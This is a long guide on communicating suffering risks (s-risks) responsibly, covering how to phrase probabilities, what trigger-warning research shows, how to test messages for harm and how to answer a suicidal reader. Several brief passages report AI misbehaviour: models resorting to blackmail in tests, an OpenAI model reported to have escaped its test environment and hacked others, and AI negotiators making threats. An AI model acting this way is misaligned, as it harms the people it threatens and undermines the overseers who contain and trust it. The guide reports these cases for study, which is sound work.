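Private circulation suits early drafts and details that would help someone build a dangerous system. Anything else is better published eventually. The Effective Altruism Foundation's unpublished guidelines, for example, caused a dispute. Forum posts feel like a conversation among colleagues, but strangers go on finding them for years. A stranger who has to scroll through several screens to learn what an s-risk is may give up or only partly understand it.

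Journalists and video makers can also cut a ten-minute interview to a 20-second clip, and they are most likely to keep a caveat if it is in the same sentence as the claim. For example, "A few researchers study terrible futures that they think are very unlikely" is harder to misuse in a clip than "Some futures could be unimaginably terrible."

Videos for a mass audience need the strictest rules, because platforms recommend them to people who did not choose the subject, including children. A child watching alone has no counsellor, unlike volunteers in the REVEAL trial, who also had a chance to leave. A child also can't do anything about s-risks and may not grasp what "very unlikely" means. Video makers could imagine the youngest person likely to watch alone and leave out whatever would be unsuitable for them. If the subject can't be covered without that material, they can use the platform's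 age restriction or choose another venue. A warning at the start is not enough, as research on warnings shows.

### The scenario

Readers need to know how a bad future could come about and what could prevent it, not what it would be like for the victims. Raising moderate fear to high fear had no measurable benefit in the fear-appeal experiments, and vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding details to an s-risk story, as with the basilisk, can make it seem more likely while making it less likely.

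A useful scenario outline describes who acts, why they do it and where somebody could interrupt them. For example, in an incidental s-risk involving artificial minds that might suffer, a company makes millions of copies of a program because copies cost little. A rule requiring the company to check first whether the program could suffer would interrupt this process.

The YouTube channel Rational Animations published an animated explainer, *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*, in 2024. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025), an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes two ideas from the video. One is a poisoned timeline in which countless future beings suffer terribly. The other is a lottery whose possible results include s-risks, where preventing extinction is like buying more tickets.

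Both images are abstract, which is a merit in a medium that can show anything. The poisoned timeline conveys that something has gone badly wrong without leaving viewers with a scene to remember at night. The lottery is riskier, because a viewer might conclude that humanity would do better to buy no tickets. Ajantaival adds that, whether or not people want more tickets, reducing s-risks makes the ones they already hold more valuable. Anyone who borrows the image should include that sentence. Games of chance also suggest familiar odds. Ajantaival mentions dice with an "S" on some faces, and one such face on a six-sided die would imply a one-in-six chance. Many people will see only the video's title, which repeats the comparison with extinction that writers can usually avoid.

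Published writing may also become training data for language models, and stories about malign AIs might teach models to act the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and had them choose between a harmful and an acceptable action in thousands of imaginary situations. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding about 1 per cent of invented documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51 per cent, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9 per cent. After the usual further training, the model with the bad examples did better than the ordinary one, though bad examples added late in training had a more lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that similar documents had little lasting effect on a larger model once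 it had learned to reason, and made no consistent difference in realistic tests. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a few conflicting examples in later training could override what a model had learned from documents. Still, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that science fiction influenced Anthropic's models when they resorted to blackmail in tests. They cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about good conduct, including stories about admirable AIs.

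Anthropic says it believes internet text about evil AIs was "the original source" of the blackmail, according to Euronews (2026). Its experiments show that good examples help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. In the forum thread *self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our ai*, one commenter wanted site owners to block the programs that collect training text, while another thought self-censorship would make no difference among the trillions of other tokens (word fragments) that models learn from. On present evidence, nobody needs to keep quiet about s-risks for the sake of future models. Explaining prevention may even help slightly, since many of the useful documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it.

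### The probability

The worst s-risks are probably very unlikely, and nobody can estimate how unlikely. These two points are hard to convey together because "very unlikely" sounds like a measurement, and a frightened reader may take "nobody knows" to mean "it could easily happen".

80,000 Hours handles probability well in the main text of its s-risks profile. It says, "We don't know how likely s-risks are", and explains that the likelihood depends on how they are defined before offering what it calls a guess. It gives reasons for expecting low odds and reasons for more concern. It also labels the profile "exploratory", so readers can see that the guess doesn't rest on years of study.

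The profile's summary is less careful. It describes s-risks as the danger of something causing vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far but gives no odds, so someone who reads only the summary won't learn how likely that is. The profile also gives a permanent totalitarian dictatorship as an example of an outcome worse than extinction. This avoids graphic detail, but a reader who lives under a dictatorship may take it as a judgment on their own life. Adding the guess to the summary and dropping that comparison would fix both problems.

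Readers can misread phrases such as "very low". When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret the probability terms in international climate reports, readers tended to take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Writers on s-risks have no agreed range to print. Some use "much less likely than extinction" instead, but its meaning depends on how likely the reader thinks extinction is. Someone who believes that AI has an even chance of killing everyone could take it to mean 10 or 20 per cent.

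A writer who has a personal estimate can give a ceiling instead of a single figure, for example "I would be surprised if the chance were above one in a hundred, but I have no data and could easily be wrong". Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. In five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, one of them on the BBC News website, people trusted a figure slightly less when it came with a numerical range, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. Those experiments used figures based on data, such as unemployment, so readers may be less forgiving of a guess about the distant future.

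Relative risks also need a stated baseline. If a new technology doubles a risk of one in a million, the risk becomes two in a million.

Stakes this large create a different problem, because almost any invented probability gives an alarming expected number of victims (the probability multiplied by the number of victims). In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to the future. At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of victims would be ten trillion, more than a thousand times the present human population. At one in a billion billion, it would still be ten million. The calculation therefore can't help readers distinguish a serious scenario from a made-up one. Like Pascal's wager, it also implies that nothing else in the reader's life matters by comparison.

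Researchers have good reasons to debate such calculations and whether anyone should act on them, and a technical paper has room to explain the assumptions. A writer addressing the public can state the scale and the odds without multiplying them. A small chance of an enormous harm is a good reason for some people to study the problem, but it doesn't oblige everyone else to think about it.

### What readers can do

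Ajantaival argues that people are usually drawn to goals that are concrete, can be finished, and are under their own control. Reducing s-risks is an abstract goal with no end point, and one person can at best slightly change the odds. Even success may produce no visible result. Ajantaival therefore recommends working on "protective factors", conditions that make many bad outcomes less likely, such as greater cooperation between rivals or safeguards that keep cruel and vengeful people from gaining power.

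The essay borrows a health analogy from Baumann. A society can reduce conflict and fanaticism without knowing which catastrophe it would otherwise face, just as people can exercise and eat well without knowing which disease they would otherwise get. Writers can honestly suggest such measures even when nobody can say which action would prevent an s-risk.

But a protective factor can be as vague as the danger. One of Ajantaival's suggestions, "Working toward optimally inclusive moral concern", is hardly more concrete than reducing s-risks and no easier to finish. Writers can avoid this problem by naming a specific task. Ajantaival also acknowledges that the field has no consensus on which factors matter most, so writers can say that the task is worthwhile for other reasons and that its effect on s-risks is a guess.

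The right task depends on the audience. These are proposals:

| Audience | What to suggest |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Test whether a system makes threats, or carries them out, when it negotiates |
| Researchers and students | Learn the field, then take up one open problem, such as how to keep AI systems from escalating a conflict |
| Policymakers | Fund that research, and ask developers for their test results |
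| General readers | Nothing specific, or a cause they would support anyway |
| Frightened readers | Stop reading about the subject for now, and talk to someone they trust |

Asking people to "support AI safety" is too broad for any of these audiences. According to 80,000 Hours, only some work on preventing AI catastrophes seems directly relevant to s-risks, mainly work on how AI systems interact with one another or with people, and on keeping design mistakes from having extremely bad results.

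A piece that recruits people should also tell them how to do the work without wearing themselves out. Ajantaival advises them to protect their sleep and exercise, to build skills gradually, and to see the work as a shared effort that doesn't depend on one person's heroism. This advice would suit the people in Greenberg's survey, many of whom had trouble switching off from work.

### Warnings

Many writers would add a content warning, a notice before distressing material that is meant to prepare readers emotionally or help them avoid it. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies and found that warnings did neither. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* gives the number of studies behind each result. Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website, lists the effect sizes from a 2022 preprint in a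 summary with the same title as the paper.

| What warnings changed | Studies | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The first result means that the average person who saw a warning was more anxious beforehand than about 67 per cent of people who saw none. Both groups were equally distressed afterwards, so that anxiety didn't help. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, points out that the findings mostly concern white adults in rich Western countries.

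In a later study, Bridgland and colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week and note each warning they came across. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress were no more likely to avoid the material. A writer therefore can't rely on a warning to keep vulnerable people from seeing a disturbing scene.

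Even so, 83 per cent of the German students surveyed by Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, thought that upsetting material should come with a warning. Most also expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand. It is reasonable to want to know what is coming even if knowing doesn't reduce distress, and a short notice can respect that preference.

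The wording of a warning seems to matter. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment by Hannah Willems and colleagues in which 143 adults watched a violent 12-minute film. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions. Another read that the film might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. Over the next three days, the group with the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than the group with the detailed one. The age-restriction group did not. All three groups were about equally anxious after the film. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the finding about memories needs to be replicated. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concluded from two studies that the best warnings name the content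 and describe the reactions it may cause.

Too much detail in a warning can also do harm. In two experiments on the screens that social media sites place over disturbing pictures, *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a detailed description of the picture made people more anxious than a screen with no description, but a brief one did not. A few specific words therefore look safer than either "TW" or a detailed description.

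The most promising addition to a warning is advice on coping. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two experiments in which people were less distressed by disturbing pictures when the screen beforehand told them to distract themselves. Telling them to think about the picture differently also helped in the one experiment that tried it. Readers of an article may benefit less, because the participants in that experiment had practised both techniques first, and a worry about the future lasts much longer than viewing a picture.

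Based on this research, a notice for a public article on s-risks might read:

> This article discusses possible futures that contain great suffering. It does not describe the suffering in detail, and researchers think the worst cases are very unlikely. If the subject upsets you, it is fine to stop reading here. You don't need to act on anything in the article.

The notice names the subject, gives enough detail that readers have little left to imagine, and suggests a way to cope. It also states the odds, so even people who stop reading there will have seen them. It doesn't claim that reading the article could harm people, because that would be inaccurate for most of them and would repeat the mistake that made Roko's basilisk famous. A technical paper with an accurate title needs no notice. In a video, the narrator should read the notice aloud, because many viewers never open the description.

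### Rewriting a lurid paragraph

The following paragraph is invented, and no research supports what it predicts for the reader.

> Within a decade, a machine will decide what happens to you. It will never sleep and never forgive. Trillions of minds will suffer without end, and yours could be one of them. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this outweighs everything else you care about. The people building it know, and almost nobody is trying to stop them. Share this before it is too late.

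The first step is to choose a venue and a purpose. Suppose the paragraph belongs in a magazine article for adults and is meant to explain why a few researchers study threats between AI systems. The last two sentences can go, because sharing the paragraph would not reduce the risk and the accusation against "the people building it" has no evidence behind it.

Next, the writer replaces the monster with a mechanism. Research on s-risks mostly concerns beings who do not yet exist, so "you" and "yours" go as well:

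> Companies and governments may one day let AI systems negotiate for them. One system might threaten something terrible to win a concession, and carry out the threat if the other side refused. With powerful enough technology, the harm could be enormous.

Then come the odds. "Within a decade" was a forecast without a source, and "one in a million" was an invented number whose only job was to make the multiplication work. The writer could add a sentence about probability at the end, but an editor might cut it and leave the frightening sentence before it. It is safer to join the two. Finally, the writer adds what people are doing about the problem:

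> Companies and governments may one day let AI systems negotiate for them. One system might threaten something terrible to win a concession, and carry out the threat if the other side refused. With powerful enough technology, the harm could be enormous. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is, though the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that the very worst futures are very unlikely. A few researchers are working on AI systems that would not make such threats, and developers could test whether a system makes them before releasing it.

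This version needs a headline that matches it, such as "Why some researchers worry about AI systems that make threats", but no content warning. It also passes the test in the 2019 checklist, since even a careless reader would struggle to find an argument for extinction in it. The original would probably spread further, just as gloomy climate messages made people more willing to share a fact about food, but most of what it spread would be false.

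### Proposed norms

Nobody has tested these norms on s-risk material. "Good" evidence below means many studies of the same technique on other topics, "moderate" means a few relevant studies or a less direct comparison, and "weak" means single cases or reasoning.

For researchers:

1. Say who made each probability estimate, which outcomes it covers and how little data it rests on. The evidence is moderate. Readers misinterpret bare phrases such as "very unlikely", and a stated range costs little trust.
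2. Explain the mechanism as fully as colleagues need, and don't portray victims. The evidence is moderate and comes from the fear-appeal experiments.
3. Keep calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers in papers that set out the assumptions. The evidence is weak and rests on the arithmetic.
4. In a paper that argues the future will probably be bad, explain early on why this does not justify violence. The evidence is weak, since no confirmed attack has come from this view, but the explanation takes only a paragraph.
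5. Don't withhold a paper for fear of what it might teach AI models. The evidence is moderate. Documents about malign AIs had small effects in a small model, and the effects mostly faded in a larger one.

For outreach:

1. State the odds near the beginning, in the same sentence as the scenario if possible. The evidence is weak. It comes from a survey of people who stopped watching a television series partway through, and from the way editors cut interviews.
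2. Don't suggest that members of the audience are likely to be victims. The evidence of harm is weak, a single reader's account, but the suggestion has no support either.
3. Ask for an action only if the audience can carry it out, and otherwise say that they need do nothing. The evidence for the first half is good, and nobody has tested the second.
4. Keep any notice short and specific, with advice on coping, and never count on it to protect anyone. The evidence that ordinary warnings don't protect people is good. The evidence for better wording is moderate at best.
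5. Make a video on an open platform suitable for a child who ignores the notice. The evidence is weak, because the youngest people in the diary study were 17.
6. In any piece that discusses suicide, list a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States and Canada or Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The evidence is moderate and comes from the studies of people who called crisis lines.

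## Testing a message for harm before release

Nobody appears to have tested a message about s-risks on members of the public. Campaigners and academics have tested messages about other dangers from AI, but nearly always to learn what changes people's minds, and none seems to have measured distress. Their experiments are still a useful guide to how such a test works and what can go wrong.

### What message tests have measured

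*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans, to find messages that would mobilise people to demand AI policy. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall.

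A ranking like this shows which messages people prefer to the others, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation on messages about AI.

Their results also show why a persuasive message isn't necessarily a safe one. People in their focus groups kept mentioning two teenagers who had died by suicide, and the paper treats public interest in such deaths as an opening for campaigners. A campaign that repeated those stories and blamed AI alone would break WHO's reporting guidelines, however well it scored. (Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

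People may not be good judges of what moves them, either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity, showed them one argument, and asked again. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it third most compelling, but it ranked third from bottom for raising their estimates. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them. The poll was informal, but it mildly supports giving readers the objections along with the argument.

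A test with no dummy text can't separate the effect of a message from noise. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four texts about catastrophic risks, each taking about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned, but Wilson had not measured their concern beforehand, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI seemed to work best, but the differences between the texts could easily have been chance.

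The most rigorous experiments tested whether stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is causing now, an objection that also applies to s-risks. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they seemed to lower ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

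That is good evidence against the objection as it applies to individual readers, but it doesn't show whether the topics compete for newspaper space or funding. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including feelings towards AI, but not participants' own emotional state.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested material closer to what worries s-risk researchers. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Among 718 people who read neutral explanations, describing AI in human terms made little difference.

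*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. These newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as greater clarity. It could equally be overconfidence, because the event lasted about an hour and presented one speaker's case, although Kestin raised counterarguments. A talk on s-risks could have a similar effect, since most of its audience would be newcomers.

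Another 40 people answered the first Harvard poll but not the second. Some probably left for unrelated reasons, and one or two may have left because they were upset. The poll was anonymous, so nobody can ask them why they left.

The third test produced the closest thing to a report of distress. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) records how focus groups reacted in July and August 2026 to two scripts about AI risk. The first quoted warnings from technology executives and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and it worked much better. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and "many were horrified". The summary presents their horror as part of the script's success.

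### Designing a test that could find harm

Suicide researchers have already run similar tests on sensitive material. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 young people to watch either a video about someone who had overcome suicidal thoughts or one unrelated to mental health. They questioned everyone before the video, just after it and four weeks later. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) used the same design to test an article on 172 psychiatric patients, nearly all in hospital, and followed them for a week. With a few changes, this design suits s-risk messages.

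The comparison text should match the message in length and format. An article about AI that leaves out catastrophe is probably best, because the comparison then separates distress caused by the frightening content from distress caused by reading about AI at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used this kind of article as its baseline. An author who can't decide whether to keep a vivid paragraph can add a third group that reads the message without it.

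The table proposes what to ask and when.

| Time | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before reading | Anxiety, low mood and hopelessness; any history of obsessive fears |
| Just after | Anxiety now; how likely the described future seems; whether there is anything useful to do; whether the reader feels obliged to do it |
| One week later | Sleep, unwanted thoughts, and time spent searching for more |
| Four to eight weeks later | The first set of questions again |

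Established scales work better than home-made ones, but the time they cover matters. The GAD-7, a common anxiety questionnaire, covers the past two weeks, so it can't detect a change that happened five minutes ago. Asking people how tense they feel at that moment can detect such a change. For hopelessness, the Beck Hopelessness Scale is useful because it asks people about their own future, not humanity's. The AI Anxiety Scale can't replace these measures because it wasn't designed to pick out fear of catastrophe.

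A message for AI developers fails if they can't name a useful response to it, while a message for the general public fails if readers think they must do something but can't say what.

Researchers can also use the questionnaire to check whether readers overestimate the odds, and whether any of them think that human extinction would be good or that violence would be justified. The comparison group answers the same questions, so researchers can tell whether the message caused these beliefs.

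Excluding people with current suicidal thoughts or a recent crisis from a test protects them, but researchers then learn little about the readers most likely to be harmed, as in the REVEAL trial. One proposal is to start with a small group of adults who aren't at high risk, fix whatever upsets them, and only later include people with a history of anxiety, with a clinician involved. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (Harness, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) tested films on people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month, but those films were meant to help them. An s-risk message offers such people no benefit, so testing it on them is much harder to justify.

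After the test, researchers should explain the study, repeat that the odds of such outcomes are uncertain and probably low, and give participants a contact and a crisis line. Participants will probably score better at follow-up than ordinary readers would, because ordinary readers get no debriefing. If participants need the reassurance, the published message should include it too.

Hou's and Hoes's teams both had approval from a university ethics committee. Kestin and Soares did not treat their poll as research on human subjects, because it was voluntary and anonymous. Anonymity protects privacy, but researchers testing for distress must be able to contact participants again, so such a test needs independent review. Someone other than the message's author should run it and decide beforehand what counts as a bad reaction.

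### How many testers it takes

Suppose that 1,000 people read a message and none is badly affected. If the true rate of harm were *p*, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. This is the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval, so up to 3,000 people in an audience of a million could still be badly affected. Dividing three by the number of testers, as with the REVEAL trial, gives the same limit, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for samples above 30. It also advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm, since they will not find distress if they never ask about it.

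If only 50 of the 1,000 had a history of severe anxiety, the same shortcut gives a limit of 6 per cent for people like them.

However, a test will probably find some cases, because some people become very anxious in any month, whatever they read. Drug researchers face the same problem. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, researchers expected about 16 of the 1,250 planned patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

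With two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the answer is about 2,300. The table assumes that 1 per cent of the comparison group has a bad reaction.

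| Rate among people who read the message | People needed per group | Extra people harmed per million readers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 40,000 |
| 3% | 760 | 20,000 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 5,000 |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 1,000 |

Even if equal numbers of people reacted badly in two groups of 2,300, the test would not rule out harm. With 23 bad reactions in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend to about 0.6 percentage points, or nearly 6,000 extra bad reactions per million people.

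If 15 per cent of participants drop out, the test needs about 5,400 people. Paying each of them for half an hour at $16.50 an hour, the rate on which Hou and colleagues based their payment, would cost about $45,000 before fees. That is reasonable for a film meant for millions but far too much for a forum post. A cheaper test with 400 people per group could detect a modest rise in average distress (0.2 standard deviations), but it would miss a severe reaction in one reader in a hundred. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 participants in four groups, so adding one question about distress might have detected a rise from 1 to 3 per cent at almost no cost.

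### After release

No affordable test can rule out rare harm, so publishers of messages with a large audience need to keep watching for it after release. Releasing a message to a small part of the audience first limits the damage if something goes wrong. In the suicide research, *Is the narrative the message?* found that the possible effects of media reports seemed to grow by the fourth week, though this may have been chance. Two months of close monitoring is a sensible minimum.

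Most of the information will come from emails and comments, which can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 20 of 400,000 viewers report distress, the reported rate is 0.005 per cent, but if only one distressed viewer in 200 writes in, the true rate is 1 per cent. Publishers can learn more from what the reports have in common, such as a particular scene or a misunderstanding of the odds. They can also check how many people leave before the odds appear, whether children are watching, and whether clips circulate without the caveats.

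These triggers are proposals, since nobody has tested any.

| What the publisher learns | Response |
|---|---|
| One reader is in serious distress | Help that reader, then reread the piece for a cause |
| Several reports mention the same passage | Rewrite or cut the passage, and note the change |
| A misleading clip is spreading | Publish a short correction and ask for the clip's removal |
| A platform is recommending the piece to children | Restrict it by age or stop promoting it |
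| A follow-up survey with a comparison group exceeds the limit set beforehand | Stop promoting the piece and withdraw it until a new version passes |
| People cite the piece to justify violence | Add a rebuttal at the top, and withdraw the piece if its own wording invites that reading |

Angry comments, or a critic who thinks the subject ridiculous, don't justify withdrawing a piece. When withdrawal is justified, the publisher can replace the piece with a short notice that gives the reason and links to a calm explanation.

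## Answering a distressed reader and moderating a discussion

People who publish on s-risks may eventually hear from a badly frightened reader, whether by email, after a talk, or in a forum post that a volunteer moderator sees first. Few authors, speakers or moderators are trained in mental health, and most will be more comfortable discussing AI than suicide. They can still help if they address the reader's safety before discussing the ideas.

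Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. People worried about someone else can also use 988, where counsellors will help them work out what to do next, according to Helpline Center's *Reporting Suicidal Comments Made on Social Media* (2026).

### A procedure for the first reply

The steps below draw mainly on three guides. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance's *Responding to suicidal content online* (2021) is for people who run online communities for adults in England and Wales. *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) is for people aged 12 to 25, and uses an asterisk to mark advice that its panels of young people and suicide-prevention experts both agreed on. #BeThe1To's *How and Why the 5 Steps Can Help* comes from a campaign linked to the 988 Lifeline. Much of this advice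 is expert judgment, and nobody has tested it on people frightened by s-risks.

1. Look for signs of crisis, such as hopelessness, feeling trapped or a burden to others, saying goodbye, or giving possessions away. A calm tone proves little. Someone used to philosophical forums may express suicidal thoughts as a question about rational choice, and that question is a sign too.
2. Ask plainly: "Are you thinking about suicide?" Asking does not plant the idea. If the answer is yes, ask whether the person has a plan, has already done anything, and is alone. Never promise to keep it secret.
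3. Match the response to the danger, as in the table below.
4. Ask who is nearby. The person usually knows best which friend or relative would help. Anyone under 18 needs a trusted adult.
5. Listen, and offer only what you can deliver. "I'll write again tomorrow evening" is better than "I'm always here".
6. Check in later, as promised.
7. Discuss the ideas only once the person is safe and wants to.

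| What the person describes | What to do |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, but no plan | Reply kindly, give a crisis line and encourage them to tell someone they trust |
| A plan, a time or a clear intention | Urge them to contact a crisis line or doctor now, and call emergency services if the plan is immediate |
| An attempt already under way | Call emergency services |

Forum readers may live anywhere, so it helps to ask a distressed reader early which country they are in. In Britain, the National Suicide Prevention Alliance recommends requesting an ambulance if the caller knows the person's full name and address, and the police otherwise. The police can use a screenshot, the time of the post and an IP address, which may reveal the person's location. The caller should tell the person what is happening unless that would increase the danger.

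A first reply might read:

> I'm sorry this has been so hard. You mentioned suicide. Are you thinking about it now? If you might act on it, please call your local emergency number. Which country are you in? I can find you a crisis line that's open. I'm not a counsellor, but I'll be online until ten tonight and will read whatever you write. Is there someone who could be with you this evening? We can talk about AI another day.

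Some well-meant replies do harm. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance warns against telling people they have so much to live for or asking them to think of their family. #BeThe1To recommends helping people find their own reasons for living instead of supplying them. Thorn and colleagues add that nobody should compare the person's distress with something bigger. People who work on s-risks could easily make that mistake because they are used to thinking about suffering on a vast scale.

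### The replies one reader received

The anonymous LessWrong reader who described a month of fear about s-risks also mentioned suicide and asked other users what they thought. Everyone who replied seems to have meant well, but they mainly examined the argument, as they would for any other post on the site.

Several replies were close to what the guides recommend. One explained that the body reacts to an imagined catastrophe as if the danger were present, and suggested breathing slowly and taking a break from the subject. Others recommended a few weeks away from it and time outdoors. One commenter offered to talk by phone, said when they would be unavailable, and told the reader that they were worth the time. The reader thanked this commenter warmly for their time and conceded to another that it might be wise to step back.

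The reader also thanked people for arguments, which makes the thread harder to judge. The reply with the breathing advice went on to speculate about consciousness after death, and the reader called it excellent. Another commenter argued that good futures were far more likely than terrible ones. The reader said this helped but raised a new scenario in the same message. The commenter then agreed that the odds were higher than they had first suggested. The reader was not reassured, multiplied some guesses together to reach a much higher figure, and returned to the subject of suicide. Over the conversation, the commenter's own estimate rose from around one in a million to more than one in a hundred, though both numbers were guesses and no new evidence had come up.

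Three things in the thread could have made matters worse. Some people tried to discourage suicide with frightening speculation about what might follow death, which gave an already terrified person something else to fear. Two participants debated whether any amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering, using hypothetical cases that would be hard for anyone in crisis to read. Several replies based the case for staying alive on the odds of a good future or on how AI was developing at the time. Someone who accepts that reasoning may reconsider suicide whenever the news is bad. The case for getting through the night doesn't depend on a forecast, so a reply can leave forecasts out.

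None of the replies appears to have given a crisis line or asked directly whether the reader was in immediate danger. The closest any came was to say that suicide would be a huge mistake if the reader was really considering it. A direct question would have been easier for the reader to answer.

### Why another answer may not help

The reader had asked whether anybody could say that the feared outcome was impossible, and nobody honestly could. Therapists often hear similar requests from people with severe health anxiety and from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who have intrusive fears and feel driven to do things that relieve those fears. Nobody can diagnose a stranger from a forum thread, but the research on these patients explains why a good answer may help for only an hour.

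Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Eight in each group sought reassurance every day. All ten people with OCD usually felt better after getting it, as did about half of those with health anxiety, but both groups consistently said the relief was brief and the doubts soon came back. One woman thought of further questions for her doctor as soon as she left the consulting room. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited only people who sought reassurance excessively, so the study doesn't show how common this cycle is.

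*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that the relief reassurance brings helps to keep the disorder going, because it stops people from finding out that their fear was mistaken. Fears about s-risks fit this cycle well, because nobody can supply the certainty that would end it and there is always another scenario to ask about. Authors and researchers are also likely to get these questions, since anxious people look for someone who seems to know. In the interviews, people with health anxiety particularly wanted reassurance from experts.

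Even professionals can give too much reassurance. *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2023) cites a warning that inexperienced therapists can spend whole sessions telling patients how unlikely their fears are, which works like another compulsive ritual. Among the 197 therapists surveyed, the 20 international experts reported less difficulty holding back reassurance than the others did.

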